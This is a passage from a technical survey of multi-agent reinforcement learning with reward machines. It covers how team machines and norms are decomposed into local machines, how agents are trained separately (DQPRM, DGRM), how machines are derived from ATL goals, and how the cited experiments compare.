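A looser protocol avoids this. The holder may use the corridor as often as it likes and may hand over the token whenever it is outside. The team machine then has four states, one for each combination of which agent holds the token and whether that agent is inside or outside. Each local machine has three states, and their composition has four reachable states, which match those of the team machine. If we delete every $t$ from the sequences this machine allows, we get exactly the sequences that the original norm allows. But agent 1 no longer has a reason to hand over the token, whereas under strict alternation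 it must do so before it can enter again.

### Relying on what cannot happen

In the grid that Corazza and colleagues use, the one-way ramp makes the bad sequence $d,g,p$ impossible. The designer can therefore leave the event sets as they are, even though the local machines would reward that sequence.

Corazza and colleagues write such facts as a causal diagram, in which arrows connect LTLf formulas, and translate the diagram into one formula. For the ramp it is

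$$\Box\big(d\rightarrow\Box\neg\bigcirc p\big)$$

where $\bigcirc\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step. In words, nobody closes the pipe at any time after somebody has unlocked the door. The formula gives an automaton $\mathsf C$ of what the environment allows. Two states are enough here. In *locked*, the events $p$ and $g$ are loops and $d$ leads to *unlocked*. In *unlocked*, $d$ and $g$ are loops and $p$ has no transition.

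The strict check compares the team machine with the composition of the local machines. The relaxed check first composes each side with $\mathsf C$:

$$\mathcal R\parallel\mathsf C\;\cong\;(\mathcal R_1\parallel\dots\parallel\mathcal R_N)\parallel\mathsf C$$

where $\cong$ means "is bisimilar to". The original generator division failed the strict check after $d,g$, where only the composition had a transition for $p$. Now $\mathsf C$ is in *unlocked* and blocks $p$ on both sides. Each side has six reachable states, which match one to one, and the only sequence that completes on either side is $p,d,g$.

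The automaton in the paper has a third state, which rejects any sequence with $p$ after $d$. This automaton passes the check under Corazza and colleagues' definition of composition, which lets one machine move alone on a shared event. If a shared event must instead move every machine that reads it or none, the designer has to leave out the rejecting state, as above, because keeping it would leave $p$ possible on one side but not on the other.

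Theorem 3 in the paper says what a pass guarantees. If every event sequence that can occur in the environment satisfies $\mathsf C$, and the relaxed check passes, then for every sequence $\xi$ that can occur,

$$\mathcal R(\xi)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\mathcal R_i(P_i(\xi))=1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

By Theorem 4, a division that passes the strict check also passes the relaxed one, whatever $\mathsf C$ is. Corazza and colleagues prove this by taking the matching of states from the strict check and pairing both states in each match with the same state of $\mathsf C$. The resulting pairs also match.

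The relaxed check changes neither local machine, so agent 2 still earns its reward for starting the generator during a flood. On the sequence $d,g$, agent 2's output is 1, agent 1's is 0 and the team's is 0, which is consistent with Theorem 3. The team stays safe because agent 1 can earn its reward only by closing the pipe first. If agent 1 unlocks the door too early by mistake, agent 2's machine gives it no incentive to wait. Agent 2 would have waited if it had been reading $p$.

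#### What the experiments measured

The same knowledge can shorten training. Corazza and colleagues combine each local machine with a causal automaton and compute the highest reward still reachable from each pair of machine and automaton states. They end the episode when that reward is 0. In the generator task, this happens as soon as agent 1 unlocks the door while the pipe is still open, so agent 1 doesn't waste more steps looking for a way back up the ramp.

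In 50 runs of the generator task, agents trained separately converged in an order of magnitude fewer steps than a centralised Q-learner, a single controller for both agents. Causal knowledge also helped the centralised learner, so part of the gain comes from that knowledge and not from dividing the task.

The second task, also run 50 times, is set after a laboratory accident that is equally likely to be a fire or a radioactive spill. Agent 1 senses only heat and agent 2 only radiation, and both must go to the tool that suits the accident. Here Corazza and colleagues used one causal diagram to pass the relaxed check and a different one to speed up training. The agents learnt the task, again with much less experience than the centralised learner needed. In a third study, on a version of the buttons task, the centralised learner did not converge within a million steps, but it was run only twice.

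These results measure how fast a team learns to finish, using the number of steps to completion. They do not measure how often agent 2 started the generator too early.

#### When the assumed knowledge is wrong

Suppose somebody replaces the ramp with stairs and the designer keeps the old automaton. The check still passes, because it takes $\mathsf C$ as an input and does not compare it with the environment. But $d,g,p$ can now occur, and if it does, both agents earn 1 while the team machine outputs 0. The proof of Theorem 3 fails at the step that assumes composing with $\mathsf C$ leaves the output for $\xi$ unchanged, which is true only if $\mathsf C$ accepts $\xi$.

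The theorem's guarantee requires $\mathsf C$ to allow every sequence that can occur. If $\mathsf C$ also allows sequences that cannot occur, the theorem still holds, and at worst a workable division fails the check. Excluding more sequences makes the check easier to pass, and an automaton that excludes every event would make any division pass.

Corazza and colleagues did not test their method with false knowledge. In the generator task, shortened training would hide the error but also limit its harm. Every episode in which agent 1 unlocks the door first would end without reward, so agent 1 would learn to close the pipe first, even though the stairs would let it go back. In another task, the supposedly impossible sequence might be the only way to finish, and the agent would then never learn to finish.

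### Exchanging states at shared events

The both-or-neither norm for signing a contract does not decompose, even though both agents read $c$, the closing of the file. This is because each agent's machine allows $c$ whether or not the other agent has signed. If each agent could see the other's state when the file closes, it could tell if only one of them had signed.

Asynchronous automata, which Wiesław Zielonka introduced in 1987, work like this. Each agent has its own set of local states $Q_i$, but an event has one joint transition function for all the agents that read it. *Synthesising Asynchronous Automata from Fair Specifications* (2025) writes it as

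$$\delta_e:\prod_{i\ \text{reads}\ e}Q_i\;\to\;\prod_{i\ \text{reads}\ e}Q_i$$

so the next states depend on the present states of all the readers together. For the contract, the function for $c$ is a small table:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Effect of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| not signed | not signed | both move to *closed* |
| signed | signed | both move to *closed* |
| signed | not signed | no transition |
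| not signed | signed | no transition |

Ordinary local machines would go to *closed* in all four rows. With the table, each agent has three local states, and together the two agents can reach five joint states, the same five as in the team machine.

Agents can also use a shared event to agree on what comes next. Mukund (2002), in *From global specifications to distributed implementations*, compares the two kinds of synchronisation and gives an example from Zielonka. Two processes repeatedly perform a shared event, after which either both do task A or both do task B. They can agree on the task during the shared event if they exchange states, but if they share only the event's name, one may do A while the other does B.

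#### Which norms this can divide

By Zielonka's theorem, as stated in *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012), such automata can recognise a set of event sequences if a finite automaton can recognise it and the set stays the same when we swap neighbouring events that no agent reads together.

Mukund adds that the theorem only lets us judge a finished run, by looking at all the agents' final states together. Suppose a norm requires exactly one of two agents to press its button. The final states show whether the team complied, but if each agent can press its button without hearing from the other, nothing prevents both from doing so. To prevent violations during a run, the norm must meet a further condition: if two events are each possible next and no agent reads both, then one followed by the other must also be possible.

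The swapping condition is Karimadini and Lin's order condition, and together with Mukund's addition it gives their choice condition. These two conditions are therefore sufficient if agents exchange states, and the synchronisation and branching conditions are no longer needed. The both-or-neither norm failed only the synchronisation condition, so the table repairs it.

The corridor norm fails the conditions that remain. Compare a lawful shift with a breach:

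$$in_1,\ out_1,\ in_2,\ out_2,\ end\qquad\qquad in_1,\ in_2,\ out_1,\ out_2,\ end$$

The sequences differ only in the order of $out_1$ and $in_2$, and no agent reads both events. Genest and colleagues note that an asynchronous automaton reaches the same joint state whichever of two such events comes first. When the agents compare states at the end of the shift, each can report one visit, but they cannot tell whether the visits overlapped. If they share an event before the second agent goes in, such as the token, they can tell from the names of events alone.

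#### A synthesised protocol and its size

A project at the University of Stuttgart generated a mutual exclusion protocol from a specification of this kind. Two processes can request, enter and leave a critical section, the software counterpart of the corridor. The researchers required the two requests to be independent but let the processes coordinate on other actions. The transitions for the two entries conflicted in the specification, so the program deleted one. As with the token, the protocol was stricter than the original rule and treated the two processes differently. The finished version used two shared variables, one with five possible values and one with four.

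Zielonka's construction would have produced 4,799 joint states for this example, which the project's heuristics reduced to 20. In general, according to Genest and colleagues, the size of the constructed automaton grows exponentially with the number of agents and polynomially with the size of the smallest automaton for the norm.

Exchanging states also makes it harder to train agents separately. An ordinary local machine updates its state from its own events. Here, agent 1 also needs to know whether agent 2 has signed, so a simulated teammate would have to supply a plausible state as well as signal that $c$ has occurred.

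### Whether any suitable local automata exist

If a division fails, the designer can use a test from Mukund to check whether other local automata with the same event sets would work. The test applies when agents share only the names of events. For each agent $i$, the designer removes the events that $i$ does not read from every sequence the norm allows, then builds an automaton that accepts exactly the resulting sequences. If the composition of these automata allows a sequence that the norm does not, no local automata for those event sets can reproduce the norm exactly.

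Failing the reward machine check is slightly weaker evidence, because merging states can lose more information than crossing out events. Suppose the norm allows only the sequences $xs$, $xb$, $ys$ and $ya$ and their prefixes. Both agents read $x$, $y$ and $s$, but only agent 1 reads $a$ and only agent 2 reads $b$. The team machine has one state after $x$, one after $y$ and a common final state. Agent 1 doesn't read $b$, so its machine merges the state after $x$ with the final state, which turns $s$ into a loop. Agent 2 doesn't read $a$, so its machine merges the state after $y$ with the final state, and $s$ becomes a loop there too. The composition then allows $xss$, which the norm forbids.

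Automata built from the crossed-out sequences do not have this problem, because they track the set of states the team could be in. After $x$ and $s$, that set contains only the final state, so a second $s$ is impossible. A designer whose machine fails the check can try this construction before changing the norm or the event sets.

*Complexity Results for Checking Distributed Implementability* (Heljanko and Ştefănescu, 2005) shows that deciding whether a deterministic team automaton has exact local automata is PSPACE-complete when agents share only names. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. For asynchronous automata that may have several initial states, the same question takes only polynomial time. Asynchronous automata are more powerful but easier to test for, because the test can compare pairs of events in the team automaton instead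 of building a composition.

If a norm cannot be divided exactly, the designer might look for a stricter norm that can be divided without adding events, but there is no general method for finding one. Genest and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a norm contains a stricter one that is closed under swapping and in which every event still occurs somewhere. Without the requirement that every event occur, the answer would always be yes, because a norm that allows no sequences is closed under swapping.

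The problem is harder still when the environment causes some of the events and the agents have to reach their goals whatever the environment does. Genest and colleagues give an algorithm for agents whose communication links form a tree, provided that each shared event involves only two agents and each environmental event affects only one. Its running time is exponential for a server with any number of clients, and each further level of the tree adds another exponential. In 2012 they did not know whether the general problem was decidable, but *From Trees to Tree-Like* (2026) reports that it has since been proved undecidable. The algorithm works for any team of two that meets the conditions on events, because a single link is a tree.

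## Training each agent on its local machine

Once a division passes the check, each local machine defines a learning problem for a single agent. Neary and colleagues solve these problems separately using an algorithm called decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM). It takes the team machine, the local event sets and a labelling function for each agent, and returns one policy per agent.

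1. Project the team machine onto each local event set.
2. Compose the local machines and compare the result with the team machine. If the two are not bisimilar, stop.
3. Start an episode for each agent in its own copy of the environment, without teammates and with its local machine in the initial state.
4. At each step, let the agent choose an action from its position and the state of its local machine. Its labelling function then returns at most one event.
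5. If no other agent reads that event, pass it to the local machine. If the event is shared, pass it on only with a fixed probability, which stands in for the teammates' agreement.
6. Update the agent's value estimates, and continue until the local machine completes or the episode runs out of steps.

Each agent uses the updates of QRM, the algorithm for a single agent with a reward machine. Agent $i$ keeps a value function $q_{u^i}$ for each state $u^i$ of its local machine, defined only over the agent's own positions and actions.

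After training, the agents enter the environment together. Each follows its own policy and tracks its own local machine, and they communicate only to synchronise. When an agent's labelling function returns a shared event, the agent checks whether the labelling function of every teammate that reads the event has returned it too. Their local machines advance only if all of these functions have returned the event.

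### Splitting the labelling function

The team's labelling function $L$ takes the positions of all the agents as input, but each agent can see only its own. It therefore needs a local labelling function $L_i$, which takes the agent's position $s_i$ and local machine state $u^i$. Neary and colleagues define $L_i$ by what is possible. It returns an event $e$ if $L$ would return $e$ for some arrangement of the teammates and some team state in the class $u^i$. For the first two agents in the buttons task, this gives:

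| Agent | Local machine state | Agent's position | Event returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\{u_I\}$ | yellow button | $yellow$ |
| 1 | $\{u_1,\dots,u_5\}$ | anywhere | $red$ |
| 1 | $\{u_6\}$ | goal | $goal$ |
| 2 | $\{u_I\}$ | anywhere | $yellow$ |
| 2 | $\{u_1\}$ | green button | $green$ |
| 2 | $\{u_2,u_4\}$ | red button | $on_2$ |
| 2 | $\{u_3,u_5\}$ | red button | $red$ |
| 2 | $\{u_3,u_5\}$ | anywhere else | $off_2$ |

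Agent 1's function returns $red$ at every step of its wait, because its teammates might be on the red button at any time. Synchronisation discards the false positives. For example, while agent 2 stands on the button alone, the functions of agents 1 and 2 return $red$ but agent 3's does not, so no machine moves.

This construction works only if $L$ meets three conditions. The first is that at most one event per agent can occur in a step, though the team can still produce several. For example, if agents 2 and 3 step onto the red button together, $L$ returns both $on_2$ and $on_3$. The team machine can read them in either order with the same result, because no agent reads both and the machine is decomposable.

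The second condition is that an agent's position and machine state together leave only one possible event, so labelling functions take the machine state as an input. Agent 2 could not tell from its position alone whether standing on the red button means $on_2$ or $red$.

The third condition is that at least one agent that reads an event must always be able to tell when the event is not occurring. This condition failed when agent 1's event set lacked $yellow$.

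For norms, the second condition is the hardest to meet, because repairing a norm often requires an agent to read more events. In the generator task, the division passes the check if agent 2 also reads $p$, the closing of the pipe. But at the start, agent 1 might be closing the pipe or unlocking the door, and agent 2 cannot tell which from its own position. Its local function would have to return both $p$ and $d$, so no valid local function exists. The corridor has the same problem if both agents read every event, since an agent that steps inside cannot tell whether the other is stepping inside too. The token cycle avoids this as long as the agents behave lawfully, because each state of a local machine then has a transition for only one event.

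A designer can avoid this by having agent 1 send the name of the event. Theorem 1 still applies, because it requires only that each machine read the right events, however they arrive. But the simulated teammate in training then has to choose between $p$ and $d$. If it always sends $p$ first, agent 2 never encounters the situation the norm covers, where the door is open and the pipe is not yet closed.

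### From event sequences to trajectories

Theorem 1 is about sequences of events. Theorem 2 carries its guarantee over to what the agents do in the environment. Let $\mathbf s_0\dots\mathbf s_k$ be a sequence of joint states and $s^i_0\dots s^i_k$ agent $i$'s part of it. Write $L(\mathbf s_0\dots\mathbf s_k)$ for the events that the team labelling function produces along the way, and $L_i(s^i_0\dots s^i_k)$ for the events that agent $i$'s machine reads after synchronisation. If the team machine is decomposable, $L$ meets the conditions above and the agents synchronise on shared events, then

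$$\mathcal R\big(L(\mathbf s_0\dots\mathbf s_k)\big)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\mathcal R_i\big(L_i(s^i_0\dots s^i_k)\big)=1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

By Theorem 1, we only need to show that each agent's machine reads exactly the projection of the team's event sequence. The proof goes through the trajectory step by step, assuming that the team machine's state $u$ has so far always belonged to the class $u^i$ that agent $i$'s machine is in.

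- If $L$ now returns an event $e$, the local function of every agent that reads $e$ returns it too. All of them confirm it, and their machines read it.
- If $L$ does not return $e$, the local function of at least one of those agents does not return it either. Synchronisation fails, and none of their machines reads it.

Either way, agent $i$'s machine and the team machine read the same events from agent $i$'s local set. By the definition of projection, the new team state again belongs to the new class, so the argument repeats.

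The last step assumes the team machine has a transition for every event $L$ returns. In the buttons task, this holds because $L$ returns $red$ only in $u_5$. A norm with missing transitions again needs the convention that an event without a transition ends the run with output 0.

Neary and colleagues also use Theorem 2 to bound the team's chance of success by the chances of its members.

### What separate training assumes

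DQPRM requires the designer to know the team machine and supply a labelling function that can be split among the agents. Each agent must observe its own position, and synchronisation must be reliable and immediate. These conditions are enough for Theorem 2, but not for training the agents separately. An agent that trains alone learns the right movements only if its teammates would not have affected them, so Neary and colleagues also assume independent dynamics. In one of their tasks, ten agents have to occupy the same grid cell, which is possible only because agents cannot block each other.

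Taken literally, the assumption is false in their own buttons task. Agent 2 cannot enter the yellow region until agent 1 presses a button, so its movement depends on a teammate. Corazza and colleagues correct the definition by letting the probabilities also depend on the local machine state, $p_i(s_i'\mid s_i,u^i,a_i)$. This state is enough for agent 2 because it records whether somebody has pressed the yellow button.

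The correction causes a problem for QRM, which uses each step to update the value functions of all the machine states. If agent 2 tries to enter the yellow region while it is closed, the agent stays where it is. Reusing that step for the machine state in which the region is open would teach agent 2 that the move fails there too. A designer has to restrict the reuse to machine states in which the same regions are open. The pseudocode for QRM in the 2021 paper has no such restriction, while Corazza and colleagues' pseudocode for DQPRM updates only the current machine state.

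### Simulated teammates

An agent that trains alone has no teammates to confirm a shared event, so Neary and colleagues simulate the confirmation. Whenever the local labelling function returns a shared event, the agent has a 0.3 probability of receiving a signal that all the teammates concerned have confirmed it. In the buttons task, agent 1 presses the yellow button and then waits, with a 30% chance at each step of receiving a signal that the red button is down.

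This removes the moving target problem. Agent $i$'s learning problem now depends only on its own movements, its local machine and a signal with a constant probability. None of these changes while its teammates learn, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process over the pairs $(s_i,u^i)$. If the reuse of experience is valid, QRM's convergence guarantee applies to each agent separately.

The simulation is optimistic, as Neary and colleagues acknowledge, because every shared event that an agent needs will arrive sooner or later. The wait is also short. If $T$ is the number of steps until the signal, its average is $1/0.3\approx3.3$. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting multiplies the value of a later reward by

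$$\mathbb E[\gamma^T]=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{1-0.7\times0.9}\approx0.73.$$

In the real team, the agent waits for its slowest teammate. A wait of 20 steps would multiply the value by $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. The simulated probability also stays at 0.3 regardless of how many agents have to agree, although ten agents usually take longer to assemble than two.

The difference is harmless for agent 1 in the buttons task, because waiting is its best option anyway. It matters when an agent must choose between waiting and acting, as with a norm. Suppose agent 2 is at the corridor without the token, five steps away from delivering a parcel worth 1, and the designer has added a penalty for entering without the token. Entering at once is worth $0.9^5\approx0.59$ minus the penalty. In training, waiting is worth $0.73\times0.59\approx0.43$, so any penalty above 0.16 teaches the agent to wait. If the real wait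 is 20 steps, waiting is worth only 0.07, and the penalty must exceed 0.52.

An agent with a fixed policy will still wait, because it acts on the estimates from its training. The optimism therefore makes it more compliant than the penalty alone would. The effect disappears if the agent keeps learning alongside its teammates, since it can discover that entering early earns a higher return.

Pressing the yellow button takes longer in the simulation than in the team. The button is a shared event, so in training agent 1 has to stand on it for 3.3 steps on average before the press counts. In the team, the first press counts immediately because agent 2's function always returns $yellow$ at that stage.

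### The 2021 experiments

Neary and colleagues tested DQPRM on the buttons task and on a rendezvous task with two agents and with ten. In the rendezvous task, all the agents have to be in a particular cell at the same time before going to their separate goals. Every task took place on a ten-by-ten grid, where agents could move in four directions or stay put. Each move had a 2% chance of slipping to an adjacent cell. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the learning rate was 0.8 and the discount factor was 0.9. At regular intervals, the researchers tested the agents together and counted the steps the team needed. They reported the median of ten runs.

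They compared DQPRM with three other methods:

- **Centralised QRM** treats the team as one agent that chooses joint actions.
- **Independent Q-learning** lets every agent learn at the same time and treat the others as part of the environment.
- **Hierarchical independent learning** also trains the agents together, but each learns a set of skills, such as going to the yellow button, and a higher-level policy for choosing among them.

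The independent and hierarchical learners had extra memory that recorded, for example, which buttons were down, so a lack of memory alone does not explain their failure.

With two agents, DQPRM found a successful team policy more than ten times faster than centralised QRM, but the hierarchical learners did slightly better than DQPRM. With ten agents, DQPRM quickly learnt to complete the task, but neither the independent nor the hierarchical learners did so in the training allowed. In the buttons task, DQPRM's policy finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical one. Neary and colleagues think this is probably because the hierarchical learners' fixed set of skills excluded the best policies.

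They ran the centralised method only on the two-agent task, because a central policy for three agents would need two billion values. For ten agents, the grid alone gives $100^{10}$ joint states and $5^{10}$ joint actions, or about $10^{27}$ state-action pairs.

The ten-agent result is the most striking, and simulated synchronisation probably explains much of it. Agents that train together get past the rendezvous only when all ten are in the same cell at once. If each were there a tenth of the time, independently of the others, that would happen about once in ten billion steps. An agent training under DQPRM only needs to reach the cell and stay for about three steps, so it practises the second half of the task almost from the beginning, while the other learners may never reach it.

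The comparison does not separate this advantage from DQPRM's other advantages. Its agents also learnt from local machines that specified the order of their subtasks, and QRM let them reuse experience. Comparing DQPRM with independent learners that had the same local machines but trained together would have isolated the effect of training agents separately. Neary and colleagues also did not vary the probability of 0.3, which Corazza and colleagues later used too.

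### What later work confirmed and changed

Corazza and colleagues confirmed that central control is computationally demanding in their version of the buttons task. They ran almost all their experiments on a machine with 6.9 GB of memory, but had to move the centralised learner for three agents to a machine with 515 GB. Their extension of DQPRM keeps the separate episodes and the simulated signal.

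Varricchione and colleagues adopted the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous as benchmarks for reward machines generated by an algorithm from a specification. They also extended separate training to WaterWorld, where positions and actions are continuous, so tables of estimates no longer suffice. They give the probability of slipping in the buttons task as 0.2, ten times the figure in the 2021 paper. Unless either figure is a misprint, step counts from the two papers are not comparable.

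*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) criticises these methods on two grounds. The first is that they rely on agents depending only weakly on each other, because learning is efficient only if the local machines are small. The corridor norm supports this criticism, since dividing it saves no machine states when both agents read every event.

The other criticism is that each event can express only a single proposition, such as "agent 1 presses the button", and not "both agents press the button". This criticism is less convincing, because $red$ in the buttons task means that two agents are on the button together.

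DQPRM also needs someone to supply the machines. In Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo's *Learning reward machines in cooperative multi-agent tasks*, the agents instead learn the machines for their subtasks.

### When neighbours affect each other

Assuming independent dynamics rules out many situations in which norms are useful, such as traffic, where one agent's movements obstruct another's. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines*. They place the agents on a graph, and each agent's next state depends on its own state and action and those of its neighbours. They call their algorithm DGRM.

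In DGRM, the designer writes a separate reward machine for each agent, and the team's objective is the average of the agents' rewards. The method does not start from a team machine and involves no projection or check.

All the agents learn at the same time. Each has a policy that depends only on its own state and machine state, and a value function that judges the policy during training. An exact value function would need the states, machine states and actions of the whole team. DGRM uses a truncated one, which takes into account only the agents within $\kappa$ steps on the graph. This works because influence spreads by one link per time step. An agent $\kappa+1$ links away cannot affect agent $i$'s reward until $\kappa+1$ steps later, and discounting has by then reduced the weight of that reward. If no reward exceeds $\bar R$, the error of the truncated value function is at most

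$$\frac{\bar R}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

The bound is loose for small neighbourhoods. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no value can exceed 10, yet the bound allows an error of 8.1 at $\kappa=1$. The allowed error falls to about 1 only at $\kappa=20$. The evidence that small neighbourhoods are enough therefore comes from the experiments.

In the first experiment, six delivery drones shared two warehouses, and a drone could pick up a parcel only if no other drone was trying to do so at the same warehouse. A drone that trained alone would never have faced this conflict. The best setting, $\kappa=0$, came close to the optimum. In this setting, each value function covers only the agent itself. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger neighbourhoods did worse because they made the tables of estimates too big.

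The second experiment simulated COVID-19 in 20 Italian regions over four weeks, using neural networks instead of tables. Each region's machine worked much like a norm, with failure states for two consecutive weeks of overloaded hospitals and for two consecutive weeks of lockdown. Travel between regions spread the disease, so a region's compliance depended partly on its neighbours. Information about neighbours was valuable in this experiment. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 increased the total discounted reward by 218%, and raising it to 2 added only another 4%.

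With $\kappa=1$, DGRM also received 119% more reward than an earlier rule that imposes a lockdown whenever a region's hospitals are close to saturation. The comparison favours DGRM because it was trained on the reward used to compare them, while the earlier rule did not account for the limit on long lockdowns. In the journal version, which has the same title, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the drones with two wireless communication tasks and kept the COVID-19 study.

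DQPRM's agents train without any contact but have to synchronise when they carry out the task, while DGRM's agents exchange information with their neighbours during training and don't need to afterwards.

Under its assumptions, DQPRM guarantees that the team machine completes exactly when all the local machines do. For DGRM, Hu and colleagues prove that training comes close to a stationary point of the average reward, a set of policies that small adjustments would not noticeably improve. Such a point can be far from the best policy. Even the best policy for the average reward may violate a joint norm, because nothing connects the individual machines to one. If Ana's machine rewarded her for locking the door and Ben's rewarded him for setting the alarm, DGRM could train both of them perfectly and the siren might still go off.

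## Deriving team machines and dividing them automatically

DQPRM, Neary and colleagues' algorithm for training agents separately, requires a designer to write the team machine and decide which events each agent reads. Researchers have since automated both jobs by deriving the machine from a goal and a rough model of the environment, and by having a program search the possible event sets. These methods usually favour whatever gets the team to the goal soonest.

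### From a goal to a team machine

Varricchione and colleagues write the goal in Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), a logic about what groups of agents can bring about. An LTLf formula describes a single run. The ATL formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$ means that the agents in group $A$ have a strategy that guarantees $\varphi$. In the fragment that Varricchione and colleagues use, $A$ is always the whole team, written $Agt$, and a goal takes one of three forms:

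- $\langle\langle Agt\rangle\rangle\bigcirc\psi$: the team can make $\psi$ true at the next step;
- $\langle\langle Agt\rangle\rangle\,\varphi\,\mathcal U\,\psi$: the team can make $\psi$ true eventually and keep $\varphi$ true until then;
- $\langle\langle Agt\rangle\rangle\Box\varphi$: the team can keep $\varphi$ true forever.

The third form covers prohibitions that never end, which completion machines do not naturally represent. Since $\varphi$ and $\psi$ may not contain temporal operators, the fragment excludes nested rules such as "whenever the alarm sounds, somebody later closes the valve".

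The model of the environment specifies a finite set of states, the propositions that are true in each state, the result of every joint action, and the propositions that each agent observes. The designer also has to make sure that the model is "safe", meaning that for every step in the model, some joint policy can carry out that step in the real environment. Varricchione and colleagues warn that a useful safe model may not exist. The designer still has to write the model by hand, but can reuse it for many goals.

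Their model of the buttons task has five states: $q_0$, where nobody has pressed anything, then $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ after the yellow, green and red buttons, and $q_4$ after agent 1 reaches the goal. The formula is $\langle\langle Agt\rangle\rangle\,\top\,\mathcal U\,goal$, where $\top$ is always true, so the team has nothing to maintain along the way. The derivation goes as follows:

1. A program called a model checker, here MCMAS, searches for a strategy that makes the formula true. The strategy must be uniform: an agent has to choose the same action in any two states that look the same to it.
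2. The strategy found has agent 1 press yellow, agent 2 press green once yellow is down, agents 2 and 3 press red once green is down, and agent 1 then walk to the goal. Running it in the model gives a chain from $q_0$ to $q_4$, called a witness.
3. The team machine is the witness with each action replaced by its effects, plus an error state.
4. For each agent's local machine, the procedure groups the states that the agent cannot tell apart.

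| Agent | Observes | States of the local machine, without the error state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $yellow,\ red,\ goal$ | $\{q_0\},\ \{q_1,q_2\},\ \{q_3\},\ \{q_4\}$ |
| 2 | $yellow,\ green,\ red$ | $\{q_0\},\ \{q_1\},\ \{q_2\},\ \{q_3,q_4\}$ |
| 3 | $green,\ red$ | $\{q_0,q_1\},\ \{q_2\},\ \{q_3,q_4\}$ |

These machines have 11 states in total, compared with 13 for the hand-written version, because the model treats the joint press of the red button as one step and has no states for an agent standing there alone.

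The grouping also avoids the chain of mergers that destroyed the corridor machine. A group lists what the agent currently observes, and an event lists changes to those observations. The current group and the event always determine the next group, so the procedure never has to merge states to make a machine deterministic.

### What the guarantee covers

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the local machines, run together, output the same rewards as the team machine, and conclude that checking whether the two are bisimilar is unnecessary. However, the theorem covers only the event sequences that the chosen strategy produces, while the bisimilarity check covers every sequence. When the whole team follows a fixed strategy in a deterministic model, each starting state produces exactly one sequence.

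For the buttons task the difference is harmless, since these local machines would also pass the check. For a norm, the most important sequences are those in which an agent departs from the strategy. In these cases, the method assumes that every agent can observe when $\varphi$ becomes false, so all the machines enter their error states together. On entering its error state, each machine outputs $-1$ if the goal has the form $\Box\varphi$. For the until form it outputs 0, and the agents lose the reward they could have earned by finishing.

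In the corridor, this assumption supplies the shared event for the breach that the projected machines lacked. The designer would add a proposition $both$, "both agents are inside", and require $\langle\langle Agt\rangle\rangle\Box\neg both$. The more obvious formula $\Box\neg(inside_1\wedge inside_2)$ would not work, because a machine enters its error state only if the event by itself implies that $\varphi$ is false, and an event lists only what has just changed. If agent 2 follows agent 1 in, the event contains only $inside_2$.

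With $both$ in place, the local machines register every first breach correctly, but they still penalise agent 1 for agent 2's intrusion. Training the agents separately would not teach them the rule. With DQPRM's simulated signal, an agent inside the corridor would face a 30% chance of a penalty at each step, even when it was there lawfully, and would learn to stay out. Without the signal, the agent would never be penalised.

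The requirement of a uniform strategy is more useful, because it can expose missing information before anyone trains anything. Suppose each agent has to take one parcel through the corridor, and let $done_i$ mean that agent $i$ has delivered its parcel and left. The goal is

$$\langle\langle Agt\rangle\rangle\;\neg both\;\;\mathcal U\;\;(done_1\wedge done_2).$$

If neither agent can observe the other's progress, the corridor looks the same to each agent before, during and after the other's trip. The strategies have no memory or clock, so each agent must either go in immediately or never go in. If both go in immediately, they breach the norm. Otherwise, at least one parcel stays where it is. The formula is therefore false, and the method produces no machine. If agent 2 can observe $done_1$, it can wait for it before going in, and the formula becomes true.

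### One strategy out of many

A machine derived this way describes one way of keeping the norm. In the parcel example, agent 1 goes first, and a team that went in the other order would earn no reward, even if it never broke the norm. This resembles the strict token cycle, except that the model checker determines which agent waits. It stops at the first strategy that works, without checking whether another would share the waiting more evenly.

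The same thing happened in a single-agent test. In an office grid, a robot had to bring coffee and mail to the office without stepping on decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues' hand-written machine lets the robot collect the two in either order, while the synthesised machine requires mail first. Over 60 runs, ordinary Q-learning converged faster with the synthesised machine, but learning with counterfactual updates converged faster with the hand-written one. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that the hand-written machine did better with counterfactual updates because it gave four experiences per real step, while theirs gave only three.

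A planner can produce a partial-order plan, which specifies only the orderings that the task needs. Trapasso and Jonsson (2025), in *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, convert such plans into a reward machine for each agent. Varricchione and colleagues also name this as a direction for their own work, but point out that if a team is allowed several strategies, its agents have to agree on one. In the corridor, the agents would have to agree on who goes first, which is the problem the norm was meant to solve.

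### How well the derived machines train agents

In the buttons task and the ten-agent rendezvous, agents learnt about as fast with the synthesised machines as with Neary and colleagues' machines. Varricchione and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, for 250,000 training steps in the buttons task and 150,000 in the rendezvous.

They also tried the rendezvous with 25 agents. Training took about as many steps as with ten, as expected when agents learn separately, but MCMAS needed 23 hours to generate the witness. MCMAS builds uniform strategies and tests them one by one, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent had only two actions in each of two distinguishable situations, 25 agents would have $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, joint strategies.

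In the continuous WaterWorld environment, two pursuers had to catch three drifting targets in a prescribed order, with both pursuers touching the last one at the same time. Each pursuer trained alone for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. A comparison pair was trained centrally for 20 million steps on the same rewards. The separately trained pair learnt both versions of the task, although the number of steps they needed varied widely. The centrally trained pair never completed either version.

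This comparison overstates the benefit of dividing the task. The centrally trained pair received the team machine's rewards but did not track its state, so they probably had no record of which targets they had already caught. A centrally trained pair that also tracked this state would have been a fairer baseline.

Only the office grid experiment, which has one agent, included a condition that had to stay true throughout. The multi-agent experiments had no such condition, so they do not test whether a team learns to respect a prohibition derived from ATL.

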